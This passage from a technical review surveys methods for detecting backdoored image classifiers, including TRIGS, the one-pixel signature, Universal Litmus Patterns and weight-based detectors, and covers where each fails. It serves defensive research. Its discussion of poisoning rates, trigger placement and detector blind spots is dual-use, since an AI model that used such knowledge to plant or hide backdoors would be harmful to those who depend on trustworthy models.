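Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived another formula that does match the weights in this case, with a similarity of 0.994. It multiplies each input by the gradient of the loss at that input and averages over the training set. It holds only once training with weight decay has converged, and it requires the labelled training data, including the rare examples. A white-box defender can read W₁ᵀW₁ directly, but this helps little in a convolutional network, because the first layer consists of small filters that apply at every position and cannot show where a trigger is.

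A more general difficulty with using G as a signature is that two networks can behave almost identically and have very different gradients. Tansley and colleagues compare x₂ with x₂ + (1/n)·cos(n²x₁). For n = 10, the two functions never differ by more than 0.1, but the second has a fine ripple. With x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the diagonal entries of G for x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 1 for the first function, and 50 and 1 for the second. In a classifier, the logit gradients can even change while every prediction stays the same.

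### Extracting a trigger from poisoned training data

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, used a matrix much like G to recover the trigger itself. Their defender has training data that an attacker has partly poisoned, but doesn't know which images are poisoned, which classes are involved or what the trigger pattern is.

Chan and Ong assume that a trojaned network contains "poison" neurons that respond only to the trigger, and that the weights of these neurons are much larger than those of others. The reason for the second assumption is that a working trigger has to outweigh the rest of the image, such as the ship in a poisoned picture of a ship. They show this in a constructed network with three hidden neurons, but they do not prove that training always produces such weights.

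If both assumptions hold, the gradient of the loss should be large at the trigger's pixels whenever the trigger is present. When Chan and Ong looked at the gradients of individual images, though, they were too noisy for the pattern to be visible. They therefore model the gradient of a random image labelled with the target class as

z = θμ + g

where μ is the trigger's contribution, θ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and g is random noise of equal strength at every pixel. If a fraction ε of the images is poisoned and the noise has variance η, the average of zzᵀ is

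εμμᵀ + ηI

where I is the identity matrix. The noise adds the same amount, η, in every direction. The poisoned images add an extra ε‖μ‖² in the direction of μ alone, so the leading eigenvector is μ. If ε is zero, the extra term disappears and the leading eigenvector has nothing to do with a trigger.

Chan and Ong poisoned a tenth of the images in one class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by adding a trigger and relabelling the images as another class. The trigger was either a faint photograph laid over the whole image or a single coloured pixel, and they tested nine pairs of classes. As predicted, the leading eigenvector looked like the trigger, but only when the pool included poisoned images.

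They then measured how strongly each image's gradient pointed along μ. The values for clean images clustered around zero and those for poisoned images clustered elsewhere, which revealed the target class and separated the two groups. In all 18 experiments, the method flagged at least 84% of the poisoned images and accepted at least 96% of the clean ones. Finally, they corrected the labels, added the recovered pattern to images of the other classes, and retrained the network for one pass through the data. Its accuracy on images with the trigger rose from at most 17% to at least 81%, and its accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point.

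This is good evidence for someone cleaning a training set, but it does not help someone who has downloaded a finished model and has only clean images, because ε is then zero. They would first have to find inputs that activate the poison neurons.

### Checking that a gradient picture depends on the network

People often display a gradient as a saliency map, an image in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a map that looks like a convincing explanation, such as one that highlights the outline of a bird when the network answered "bird", may not depend on anything the network has learned.

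"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the saliency map changes. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

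Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised many layers, the signs of the values were unrelated to the original ones, but the bird was still visible in the map because it came from the image rather than the network.

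Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to convolution. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

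*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that the outputs of methods which leave backpropagation unmodified change when the network's weights are randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these checks depends on the data, so a method that fails on one dataset may pass on another. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

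A gradient can depend on a network's weights, as it should, and still highlight pixels that carry no information about the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested plain gradients on images made of two blocks, one with the information needed to classify the image and one with none. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

### Why robust training gives recognisable gradients

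The input gradients of an ordinary image classifier look like noise, whereas those of an adversarially robust one often look like parts of the object. A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to the image do not easily change its answers. Developers usually achieve this by adding adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the image, so adversarial training is not the only cause. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that training classifiers to have recognisable gradients made them more robust.

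Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, base their explanation on the fact that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Ordinary training tests the network only on that part and hardly constrains how the score changes outside it.

For example, suppose each image has two pixels, which are always equally bright in the training data. A unit with weights (1, 1) and one with weights (11, −9) give the same score to every training image. The second unit's gradient looks arbitrary, and changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves its score by 2, compared with 0.2 for the first. If training also penalises the squared length of the gradient, the penalty is 2 for the first unit and 202 for the second, so training settles on (1, 1).

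The same reasoning applies to real photographs. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity to the differences between plausible photographs to classify them. Sensitivity in other directions does not improve its accuracy on the training data, so the network loses that sensitivity first. The remaining gradient consists mostly of changes that lead from one plausible image to another, which is why people recognise things in it.

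Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that lead away from plausible images, while their sensitivity to other changes stayed about the same. Over this range, the networks' gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, used as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. With still stronger training, the networks also lost useful sensitivity to the other changes, and both their accuracy and the resemblance declined. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

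Noisy gradients are therefore normal in a clean network and are not a sign of tampering. A defender who receives a finished network had no control over its training, and retraining it to get clearer gradients would change the network under inspection.

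## Building a model signature from optimised inputs

A detector can use unrecognisable images as long as clean and trojaned models produce numerically different ones. TRIGS, the method of Hussein and colleagues, optimises images for every class of a suspect classifier, stacks them into a signature, and passes it to a detector trained on shadow models. The method does not involve reconstructing the trigger.

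### From a classifier to a stack of images

For a classifier with K classes, TRIGS makes 2K images. For each logit, one image lowers it as far as possible and another raises it. If fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i, the minimising image is

aᵢ = arg min fᵢ(x) + λ₁‖x‖ + λ₂TV(x)

and the maximising image comes from the same formula with −fᵢ(x) in place of fᵢ(x).

Each search starts from a random image and takes 200 steps with the Adam algorithm, which divides each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. A pixel with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. Hussein and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for two of their three collections of models and 10 for the third, a set of CIFAR-10 classifiers. At a rate of 10, a pixel can end up about 2,000 away from its starting value, while ordinary pixel values lie between 0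 and 1. They therefore rescaled every finished CIFAR-10 image to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

The penalties are weak. Total variation, here with absolute differences in place of the square root, has a weight λ₂ of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the collection. One white pixel on a black image adds 12 to the total variation (four differences in each of three colours), so at the lower weight its penalty is 0.012 of a logit. A working trigger changes the logits by far more, so this penalty is unlikely to erase it the way the heavier penalty did in the four-pixel example. Hussein and colleagues say that without any penalty the images might contain no useful patterns, but they don't report testing this.

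### Why a trigger marks the images of other classes

TRIGS relies on a trigger affecting the images of other classes as well as those of its one target class. The way poisoned training works gives a reason to expect this.

If a training image shows a cat with the trigger on it but is labelled "dog", the network might give "cat" a probability of 0.9, "dog" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. With the usual loss function, training pushes each logit by the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest) minus the probability, so it pushes the dog logit by +0.95 and the cat logit by −0.9. The network thus learns to treat the trigger as evidence against "cat" almost as strongly as evidence for "dog". Since the attacker poisons images from every class, the trigger also becomes evidence against "ship", "horse" and "frog". Drawing the trigger is then an easy way to minimise the ship logit, for example.

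A small linear classifier with four pixels illustrates this. It has two ordinary classes, A and B, and a target class T, and the fourth pixel holds the trigger:

- A = x₁ − 2x₄
- B = x₂ − 2x₄
- T = x₃ + 4x₄

Without the trigger, the image (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 for A and 0 for the others. With the trigger, (1, 0, 0, 1) scores −1 for A, −2 for B and 4 for T. If the penalty is again half the squared norm, the six optimised images are:

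| Logit | Maximising image | Minimising image |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, −2) | (−1, 0, 0, 2) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, −2) | (0, −1, 0, 2) |
| T | (0, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, −1, −4) |

The trigger pixel stands out in all six images, while each ordinary pixel is non-zero in only two. In a clean classifier with the same ordinary weights, the fourth pixel would be zero in every image.

### Eleven statistics per pixel

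Stacking the 2K images, each with three colour channels, gives 6K channels, or 6,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. TRIGS can reduce this to a fixed number by computing 11 statistics at each pixel position across all the channels: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, lower quartile, median and upper quartile, and the counts in four histogram bins. It does this once for the minimising images, once for the maximising images and once for both together, which gives 33 channels for any number of classes.

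In the four-pixel classifier, the mean over all six images is zero at every pixel, so it doesn't distinguish the trigger pixel from the others. But the standard deviation is about 2.8 at the trigger pixel and 0.6 at each of the others, and the minimum and maximum are −4 and 4 at the trigger pixel and −1 and 1 at each of the others.

The statistics also make the order of the classes irrelevant. In the full stack, a trigger aimed at class 3 has its strongest effect in different channels from one aimed at class 7, and the detector has to learn both cases from examples. The two triggers produce similar statistics. However, the statistics don't preserve which class a value came from, or whether two unusual values at different pixels came from the same image.

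The detector is a ResNeXt-50, a standard image classifier, with its first layer widened to accept the signature as an image with 33 channels (or 6K, if the defender skips the statistics). It outputs "clean" or "trojaned".

### What a signature costs

The size of a signature and the number of optimisation steps follow from the number of classes and the size of the images:

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
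|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Image size | 32×32 | 64×64 | 224×224 |
| Optimised images | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Numbers in the full stack | 61,440 | 4.9 million | 301 million |
| Numbers after the statistics | 33,792 | 135,168 | 1.66 million |
| Optimisation steps | 4,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 |

At four bytes per number, the full stack for one ImageNet model takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and the statistics take up 6.6 megabytes. The stack also needs a much larger detector. With 6,000 input channels, the first layer of a ResNeXt-50 has 18.8 million weights, compared with about 100,000 for 33 channels.

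The statistics save storage and make the detector easier to train, but they don't reduce the optimisation needed, because the program still has to make all 2,000 images first. The 400,000 steps take about a third as many passes through the model as training it for one epoch, which uses each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images once.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed several other detectors that optimise inputs class by class. For a model with 200 classes, these took from about half an hour to more than a day on a machine with two graphics cards. That may be acceptable for a company vetting one model but not for a site that hosts millions.

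Training the shadow models requires further computation. For ImageNet, Hussein and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 of them. They reduced the computation by starting every shadow model from the same pre-trained network and training it for a single epoch, but making the models still took about three times as many passes as computing their signatures. A defender has to do this only once for each task and can then check any number of suspect models with the same detector.

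### Results on three collections of models

Hussein and colleagues tested TRIGS on two public collections and one of their own. Half of the models in each are clean.

The CIFAR-10 collection has 1,000 models for training the detector and 200 for testing it, all based on an older convolutional design called VGG. The Tiny ImageNet collection has 2,000 training models and 200 test models, based on a small version of ResNet, which is also convolutional. The two collections use 20 trigger patterns, ten only in the training models and ten only in the test models, so the detector cannot score well by memorising the patterns. In the CIFAR-10 models, however, the trigger is always in a corner of the image.

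The researchers' own collection consists of 1,200 vision transformers that each have 1,000 classes, split into 1,000 models for training and 200 for testing. Each trojaned model has its own trigger, a random coloured patch covering 2% of the image, which the researchers placed at random positions in 1% of the training images. The trojaned models were 78% to 79% accurate on clean images, about the same as the clean models. When the trigger was present, the trojaned models' accuracy fell to almost zero on every class except the target.

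The table gives the AUC that Hussein and colleagues measured for each version of TRIGS and for three earlier detectors. Universal Litmus Patterns feeds every suspect model the same few optimised probe inputs, K-Arm tries to reconstruct a small trigger, and MM-BD checks for a class whose logit can exceed the others by an unusually large margin.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
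| TRIGS, maximising images only | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| TRIGS, minimising images only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TRIGS, both sets of images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.64 | 0.74 | – |
| K-Arm | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The earlier detectors' scores depend a lot on how they are run. In *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, K-Arm scored 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on Tiny ImageNet, while TRIGS had the same scores as in the table. That version also left out MM-BD, the only one of the three earlier detectors that comes close to TRIGS on the convolutional models.

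Most of the variation that Hussein and colleagues report for TRIGS comes from training the detector repeatedly, usually ten times. They do not report recomputing the signatures from new random starting images, so their figures may understate how much chance affects the result for a single suspect model.

### Minimisation worked better than maximisation

On CIFAR-10, the maximising images alone, which are the familiar feature visualisations, gave an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. The minimising images gave 0.96, and the statistics, which use both sets, gave 0.99. Minimisation also did better than maximisation on the other two collections. Hussein and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had concentrated on maximisation.

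In a linear classifier, the two sets of images would be equally informative. One possible reason for the difference in a deep network is that the trigger helps to minimise every logit except the target's (nine of the ten in CIFAR-10) but helps to maximise only the target's. An image that maximises another logit, such as cat, only has to lack the trigger, so its corners look ordinary. In the example signatures from Hussein and colleagues, the trigger's mark is visible in the corners, mainly in the minimising images, which fits this account.

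This can't be the whole explanation. The trigger helps to maximise only one of the 200 logits on Tiny ImageNet, yet the maximising images scored 0.93 there. The very different learning rate and the rescaling may have hurt maximisation on CIFAR-10 in particular. Hussein and colleagues did not vary these settings, so the size of the gap on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other models.

### Why the statistics did worse on ImageNet

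On the vision transformers, the full stack of both sets of images scored 0.94 and the statistics scored 0.84. The detector misclassified about 26 of the 200 test models when it used the full stack and about 48 when it used the statistics.

A stack this large would suggest the opposite, because the detector had to fit 18.8 million weights in its first layer alone from 1,000 examples. The researchers also chose each target class at random, so their 500 trojaned training models covered only about 40% of the 1,000 classes. About 60 of the 100 trojaned test models would have had a target class that was not a target in training. A score of 0.94 is hard to explain unless the detector picks up marks in the images of other classes, so it is some evidence for the idea behind TRIGS.

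The statistics must therefore discard useful information. If the mark is strong only in the target class's images, it affects 2 of the 20 images for a CIFAR-10 model but 2 of 2,000 for an ImageNet model. Two images in 2,000 hardly change a mean or a quartile, so the mark might show up only in the minimum or maximum. Replacing the three quartiles with seven evenly spaced quantiles had no clear benefit, while using more histogram bins helped slightly.

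The number of classes and the transformer architecture are more likely causes of the poor result than the random trigger positions, but no experiment so far separates the two. Random positions could matter because a mark that falls in a different place in each image would not add up at any one pixel. However, the statistics worked very well in a later experiment on Tiny ImageNet that also placed triggers at random positions.

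### Less data, another architecture, fewer shadow models

In the main tests, the shadow models closely resembled the suspect models. Hussein and colleagues made the task harder in further experiments on Tiny ImageNet, using the statistics.

The researchers first gave the defender much less data than the attacker. The attacker trained on 50,000 images, half of the training set, while the defender trained shadow models on a separate 4% to 10%. These shadow models were poorly trained, so the researchers had to poison 5% of their data to make the trigger work reliably, compared with 2% for the attacker's models. Despite these differences, detection was still excellent when the defender had 6% of the training set, or 30 images per class.

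Changing the architecture reduced performance more. When the shadow models were small ResNets and the suspect models were VGG networks, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. At that level, a high score gives a defender some evidence but is hardly enough to reject a model. The test covers only one change, between two convolutional designs, so it does not show how the method would perform on a transformer.

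Reducing the number of shadow models from 1,000 to 250 made little difference, especially when the defender had at least 8% of the data. Performance was noticeably worse with 100 shadow models.

These tests are encouraging for a defender who has little data but knows the task. The defender still has to train new shadow models for each task. In principle, the 33 channels would let one detector handle classifiers with different numbers of classes, but Hussein and colleagues did not try this.

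### The one-pixel signature

Hussein and colleagues consider the method in *One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) the most similar to TRIGS. That method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients or weights.

The defender starts from a plain image I₀, normally black, and changes one pixel at a time. For each pixel, the defender tries every brightness value and records the highest probability that each class reaches:

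S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(k | I₀ with pixel (i, j) set to v)

This gives one channel per class, each the size of the input image. A digit classifier with 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes has a signature of 7,840 numbers. With 256 brightness values, building the signature takes 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 queries, and each query returns the probabilities for all ten classes. As in TRIGS, a detector trained on shadow models then classifies the signature.

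Because the method tries every value of each pixel, it can find responses that gradients miss. The dormant unit in the previous section, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 10·ReLU(x₄ − 0.5), has a zero gradient for the trigger pixel x₄ when the image is black. Setting one pixel at a time to full brightness gives an output of 1 for each ordinary pixel and 5 for the trigger pixel. But if the trigger needed two bright pixels together, as in 10·ReLU(x₄ + x₅ − 1.5), no single pixel would activate the ReLU. Real triggers usually consist of many pixels, so the one-pixel signature works only if the network already responds to part of the trigger.

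Huang and colleagues found signs that networks do this. They averaged the signatures of 300 clean and 300 trojaned models and compared the highest values. For handwritten digits these were 0.27 for the clean models and 0.33 for the trojaned ones, and for traffic signs 0.03 and 0.08. The signatures of trojaned models also varied more from pixel to pixel. (For ImageNet they give 0.07 and 0.90, which does not fit their remark that the difference is smaller for complex datasets.)

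Each class's channel also omits pixels that only make that class less likely. One of the values tried is black, which leaves the image unchanged, so S_k can never be lower than the probability for the plain black image. The one-pixel signature is therefore a form of maximisation, and it leaves out the kind of evidence that worked best for TRIGS on CIFAR-10.

### How well the one-pixel signature detects triggers

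Huang and colleagues trained the detector on models with random patches as triggers and tested it on models whose triggers were small pictures of clothing. Half of the models in each set were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared their method with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger for each class:

| Dataset | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
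| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 60.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 88.5% | 60.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 88.7% | 54.4% |

One cannot compare these accuracies directly with the AUCs for TRIGS, since the models, triggers and measures are all different.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar architectures by training it on two of three kinds of digit classifier and testing it on the third. Its accuracy was 85.2% on LeNet, 80.0% on VGG and 76.5% on ResNet. The ResNet results had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so a single detector could easily have been much better or worse than the average. The method can compute a signature for any architecture, but the detector still depends on the architectures it was trained on.

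For digits, 25 clean and 25 trojaned shadow models were enough for about 95% accuracy, while traffic signs took 175 of each to reach 87%. Huang and colleagues then treated every class's channel as a separate training example, which multiplies the number of examples by the number of classes. With 100 models of each kind, this raised the accuracy on traffic signs to 97%. If only the target class's channel contained a mark, this would probably have made the detector worse, because most of the examples labelled "trojaned" would have looked clean.

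### Pixels against classes

The computation needed for the one-pixel signature grows with the number of pixels, while for TRIGS it grows with the number of classes. For a 32 by 32 image with ten classes, the one-pixel signature needs 262,144 queries and TRIGS needs 4,000 optimisation steps. For a 224 by 224 image, the one-pixel signature needs 12.8 million queries if all three colour channels of a pixel change together. TRIGS needs 400,000 steps for 1,000 classes, but still only 4,000 for ten.

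TRIGS loses this advantage when the defender has no access to the weights. Hussein and colleagues say their method also works with black-box access, but they report no experiment that tests this. If the defender estimated each gradient by changing one input value at a time, every step on a 224 by 224 colour image would take 150,529 queries, and building the signature of an ImageNet model would take about 60 billion. Other ways of estimating the gradient need fewer queries but are noisier, and nobody has shown how they would affect the signature.

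### Reading the weights instead

A white-box defender could also skip the images and give the weights directly to a detector. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a linear detector, which multiplies selected weights by fixed coefficients and adds the results. The detector had an AUC of 0.98 on vision transformers that the organisers of a detection contest had fine-tuned from a common pre-trained model.

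This matters for the best-known result of TRIGS, because its vision transformers also have a common ancestor. (The ancestor also matters when using such signatures to identify models.) A detector can therefore subtract the ancestor's weights and use only the changes made by fine-tuning. Hussein and colleagues did not compare TRIGS with any detector of this kind, so their 0.94 does not show that finding these triggers requires 400,000 optimisation steps.

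Optimised images should have an advantage over raw weights when models start from different random weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the table of weights but not the function the network computes, so its optimised images stay the same. Huster and colleagues ran into this problem with their basic detector, which scored 0.54 on digit classifiers trained from scratch. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, which removes the effect of such swaps, raised the score to 0.87. It also raised the score for vision transformers trained from scratch from 0.44 to 0.90.

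Optimised images also have the same format whatever the architecture, while this weight detector needs a separate set of about 50 training models for each architecture. Reese and colleagues add that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where a trojan's trace is too small to stand out statistically.

Yu and colleagues used only the final layer and looked for a class whose weights and bias differ from those of the other classes. On 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models, their method caught 97.2% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones, taking about a thousandth of a second per model. On a larger set, the false alarm rate rose to 4.2%. They chose the method's features and thresholds using another 1,024 models, 864 of them trojaned, so it also depends on the defender knowing what to expect.

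Their benchmark is one of the largest so far, with more than 5,000 trojaned models, 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, but they tested neither TRIGS nor the one-pixel signature. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 16,896 models but also tested neither method, though it mentions the one-pixel signature. It found that MM-BD does little better than guessing on vision transformers, as Hussein and colleagues had reported. The results for TRIGS still come only from its authors' own experiments.

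### Triggers and training sets that the tests leave out

Hussein and colleagues tested only small patches. A trigger can also be a faint pattern over the whole image, a slight warping or a change of colour depth. Such a trigger would spread its mark over every pixel, so a detector that relies on a bright spot might miss it. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found that transformers process fixed patches differently from subtle, distributed triggers, which may complicate detection further.

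The work of Yang and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Their detector, which uses a model's responses to probe inputs, was trained only on random pixel patterns of varying size and transparency. On digit classifiers whose trigger was a pattern of stripes across the whole image, it had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the architecture. It is unknown whether optimised images would do as well.

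Each trojaned model in the TRIGS experiments also has one trigger with one target class, and the trigger works on images of every other class. If a trigger worked only on images of cats, training would not push the network to lower its "ship" or "frog" score when the trigger is present. By the reasoning above, the trigger should then mark the optimised images for "cat" and the target class but few of the others.

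Huang and colleagues allowed a model to have several different triggers. They also tested 100 models on all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger shifts every class to another one. The one-pixel signature detected more than 95% of these attacks, while Neural Cleanse was right only about half the time.

Perhaps the most serious gap concerns suspect models that are unlike the shadow models. In one round of the contest that Huster and colleagues entered, the organisers used different kinds of models and triggers for training and testing. The weight detector scored 0.52 in that round, compared with 0.89 or more in the five other rounds on the contest's active leaderboard. The best entry in that round scored 0.93 by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Unlike a trained detector, a reconstructed trigger can be checked on the suspect model itself.

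Yang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained their detector on models for ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models for ten other classes. For three vision transformers, the AUC fell from 0.80–0.88 to 0.73–0.81. An unfamiliar architecture could reduce performance more. Xu and colleagues' detector, which also relies on shadow models, scored 0.87 to 0.97 on traffic-sign models with architectures it had seen in training and 0.52 to 0.57 on those with three other architectures.

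Clean models can also be unfamiliar to a detector. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, one optimisation-based detector caught 88% of the trojaned models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. They suggest that the variety of clean models, trained from scratch with different random seeds, made its decision boundary less reliable. Adversarial training changes a model even more, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that earlier scanning methods did much worse when the trojaned model had also been adversarially trained. Because this training changes the input gradients that TRIGS uses to build its images, a defender would have to include adversarially trained networks, both clean and trojaned, among the shadow models before trusting the result.

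## Probe inputs trained across many models

TRIGS runs a new search for every model it examines. A defender with many models to check can instead search once, over a population of shadow models, for a few probe inputs that clean and trojaned models respond to differently. To check a new model, the defender then only has to feed it those probes and read its outputs.

### One search for the probes and the detector

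Suppose the defender has n shadow models, f₁ to fₙ, and labels each one bᵢ = 1 if it is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The signature of a model is the list of its outputs on k probes:

rᵢ = [fᵢ(x₁), fᵢ(x₂), …, fᵢ(x_k)]

With ten probes and ten classes, this is 100 numbers. A detector D with weights θ turns them into a score, and the defender trains the probes and the detector together:

minimise Σᵢ L(D_θ(rᵢ), bᵢ) over x₁, …, x_k and θ

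where L is the detector's loss.

Backpropagation runs from the loss back through the detector, which gives the gradient for θ, and then on through each shadow model to the probes. The shadow models' own weights stay fixed. The gradient for a probe xⱼ is

Σᵢ Jᵢ(xⱼ)ᵀ gᵢⱼ

where Jᵢ(xⱼ) is the Jacobian of model i at that probe and gᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with the model's outputs there. Each step therefore moves the probe along a weighted sum of input gradients from the whole population. The defender trained the shadow models and so can compute all of this. The suspect model only has to return its outputs, so black-box access to it is enough.

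Four small models with one output each show what the search looks for:

- Clean: x₁ + x₂
- Clean: 3x₁ + x₂
- Trojaned: x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃
- Trojaned: 3x₁ + x₂ + 4x₄

Suppose the detector treats a high output as a sign of a trojan but still gives each of the four models a 50% chance of having one. The step on the probe is proportional to the trojaned models' gradients minus the clean models' gradients, (4, 2, 4, 4) − (4, 2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 4, 4). The ordinary weights cancel, leaving the weights on both triggers. The probe (0, 0, 1, 1) gives an output of 0 for both clean models and 4 for both trojaned models. An ordinary image such as (1, 1, 0, 0) doesn't separate the two groups, because it gives outputs of 2 and 4 in each.

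The probe can miss triggers that differ from those in the models it was trained on. For example, a suspect model with its trigger on x₂ would output 0 for (0, 0, 1, 1) and pass as clean.

### Reading a network's design from a single label

The same kind of search can reveal things other than trojans. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) used it to infer the design and training of black-box digit classifiers.

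Their simplest method, kennen-i, has one probe and no separate detector. It reuses the classifier's own labels as answers to a different question. To find out whether a network has max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small block of neurons), the search looks for an image that networks with such layers classify as "1" and networks without them as "0":

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) over the shadow models f

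where y is 1 or 0 depending on the layers. This is ordinary classifier training with the roles reversed, because the image changes and the networks stay fixed. Each probe can answer only one question, with at most ten possible answers.

A second version, kennen-o, sends 100 ordinary digit images and trains a small network to interpret the output probabilities. The combined version, kennen-io, trains both the 100 probes and the interpreter, as in the joint objective above.

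Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 digit classifiers with randomly chosen designs and training settings. They dropped those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which left 11,282 models. They used 5,000 of these as shadow models and another 1,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 12 properties they tested:

| Property | Guessing | kennen-i (1 probe, label only) | kennen-o (100 ordinary images) | kennen-io (100 trained probes) |
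|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 50.0 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Activation function | 25.0 | 43.5 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Training algorithm | 33.3 | 45.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Part of the dataset used | 14.3 | 29.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 34.9 | 52.7 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

The label a network gives a single image is enough to tell, about 19 times out of 20, whether the network uses max-pooling. Oh and colleagues suggest that kennen-i does best on properties tied to the spatial structure of the input.

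Training the probes matters most when the model returns little information. If kennen-o gets only the top label for each of its 100 ordinary images, its average falls to 39.5%, well below what kennen-i achieves with a single label. The labels help kennen-o little because good digit classifiers nearly all give the same top label to an ordinary digit.

The method also worked fairly well on unfamiliar networks. Oh and colleagues trained kennen-io on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested it on networks with four of each, where it kept 81% of its advantage over guessing. But they had trained all the models on the same dataset, and *DREAM* (2024) points out that the training data of a real black-box model is usually hard to get. DREAM instead collects other data whose classes overlap with those of the target, and looks for features that carry over across datasets.

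### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, used the joint search to detect trojans. They fed one, five or ten patterns to each network, concatenated the logits, and classified the result with a softmax layer. A total variation penalty kept the patterns smooth. During the search they also switched off random neurons in the shadow models, so that the patterns would depend less on any particular network.

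They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 models for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture. Half of the models in each set were trojaned, and the test models had different trigger patterns from the shadow models. Each trigger was meant to work on only one source class. This is also true of the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet collections that Hussein and colleagues took from this work, although they describe an attack that adds the trigger to images of every class. TRIGS's high scores on those two collections therefore come from models with source-specific triggers.

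Kolouri and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Models | Ten noise images | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The noise images went through the same kind of detector, so the difference comes from training the patterns. Kolouri and colleagues think each pattern becomes a collection of many possible triggers, like the probe (0, 0, 1, 1) in the example, and that a trojaned network responds because part of the pattern resembles its own trigger.

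The patterns still worked, but less accurately, when the trigger size changed. Patterns trained on traffic-sign models with 7 by 7 pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on models with 5 by 5 triggers, and 0.80 the other way round. They also worked between VGG and ResNet networks, though again less accurately than within one architecture.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu and colleagues use the same joint objective with ten probes and a two-layer detector. Their main addition is a much more varied population of trojaned shadow models. For each one, they draw a random trigger and add it to training images by the formula

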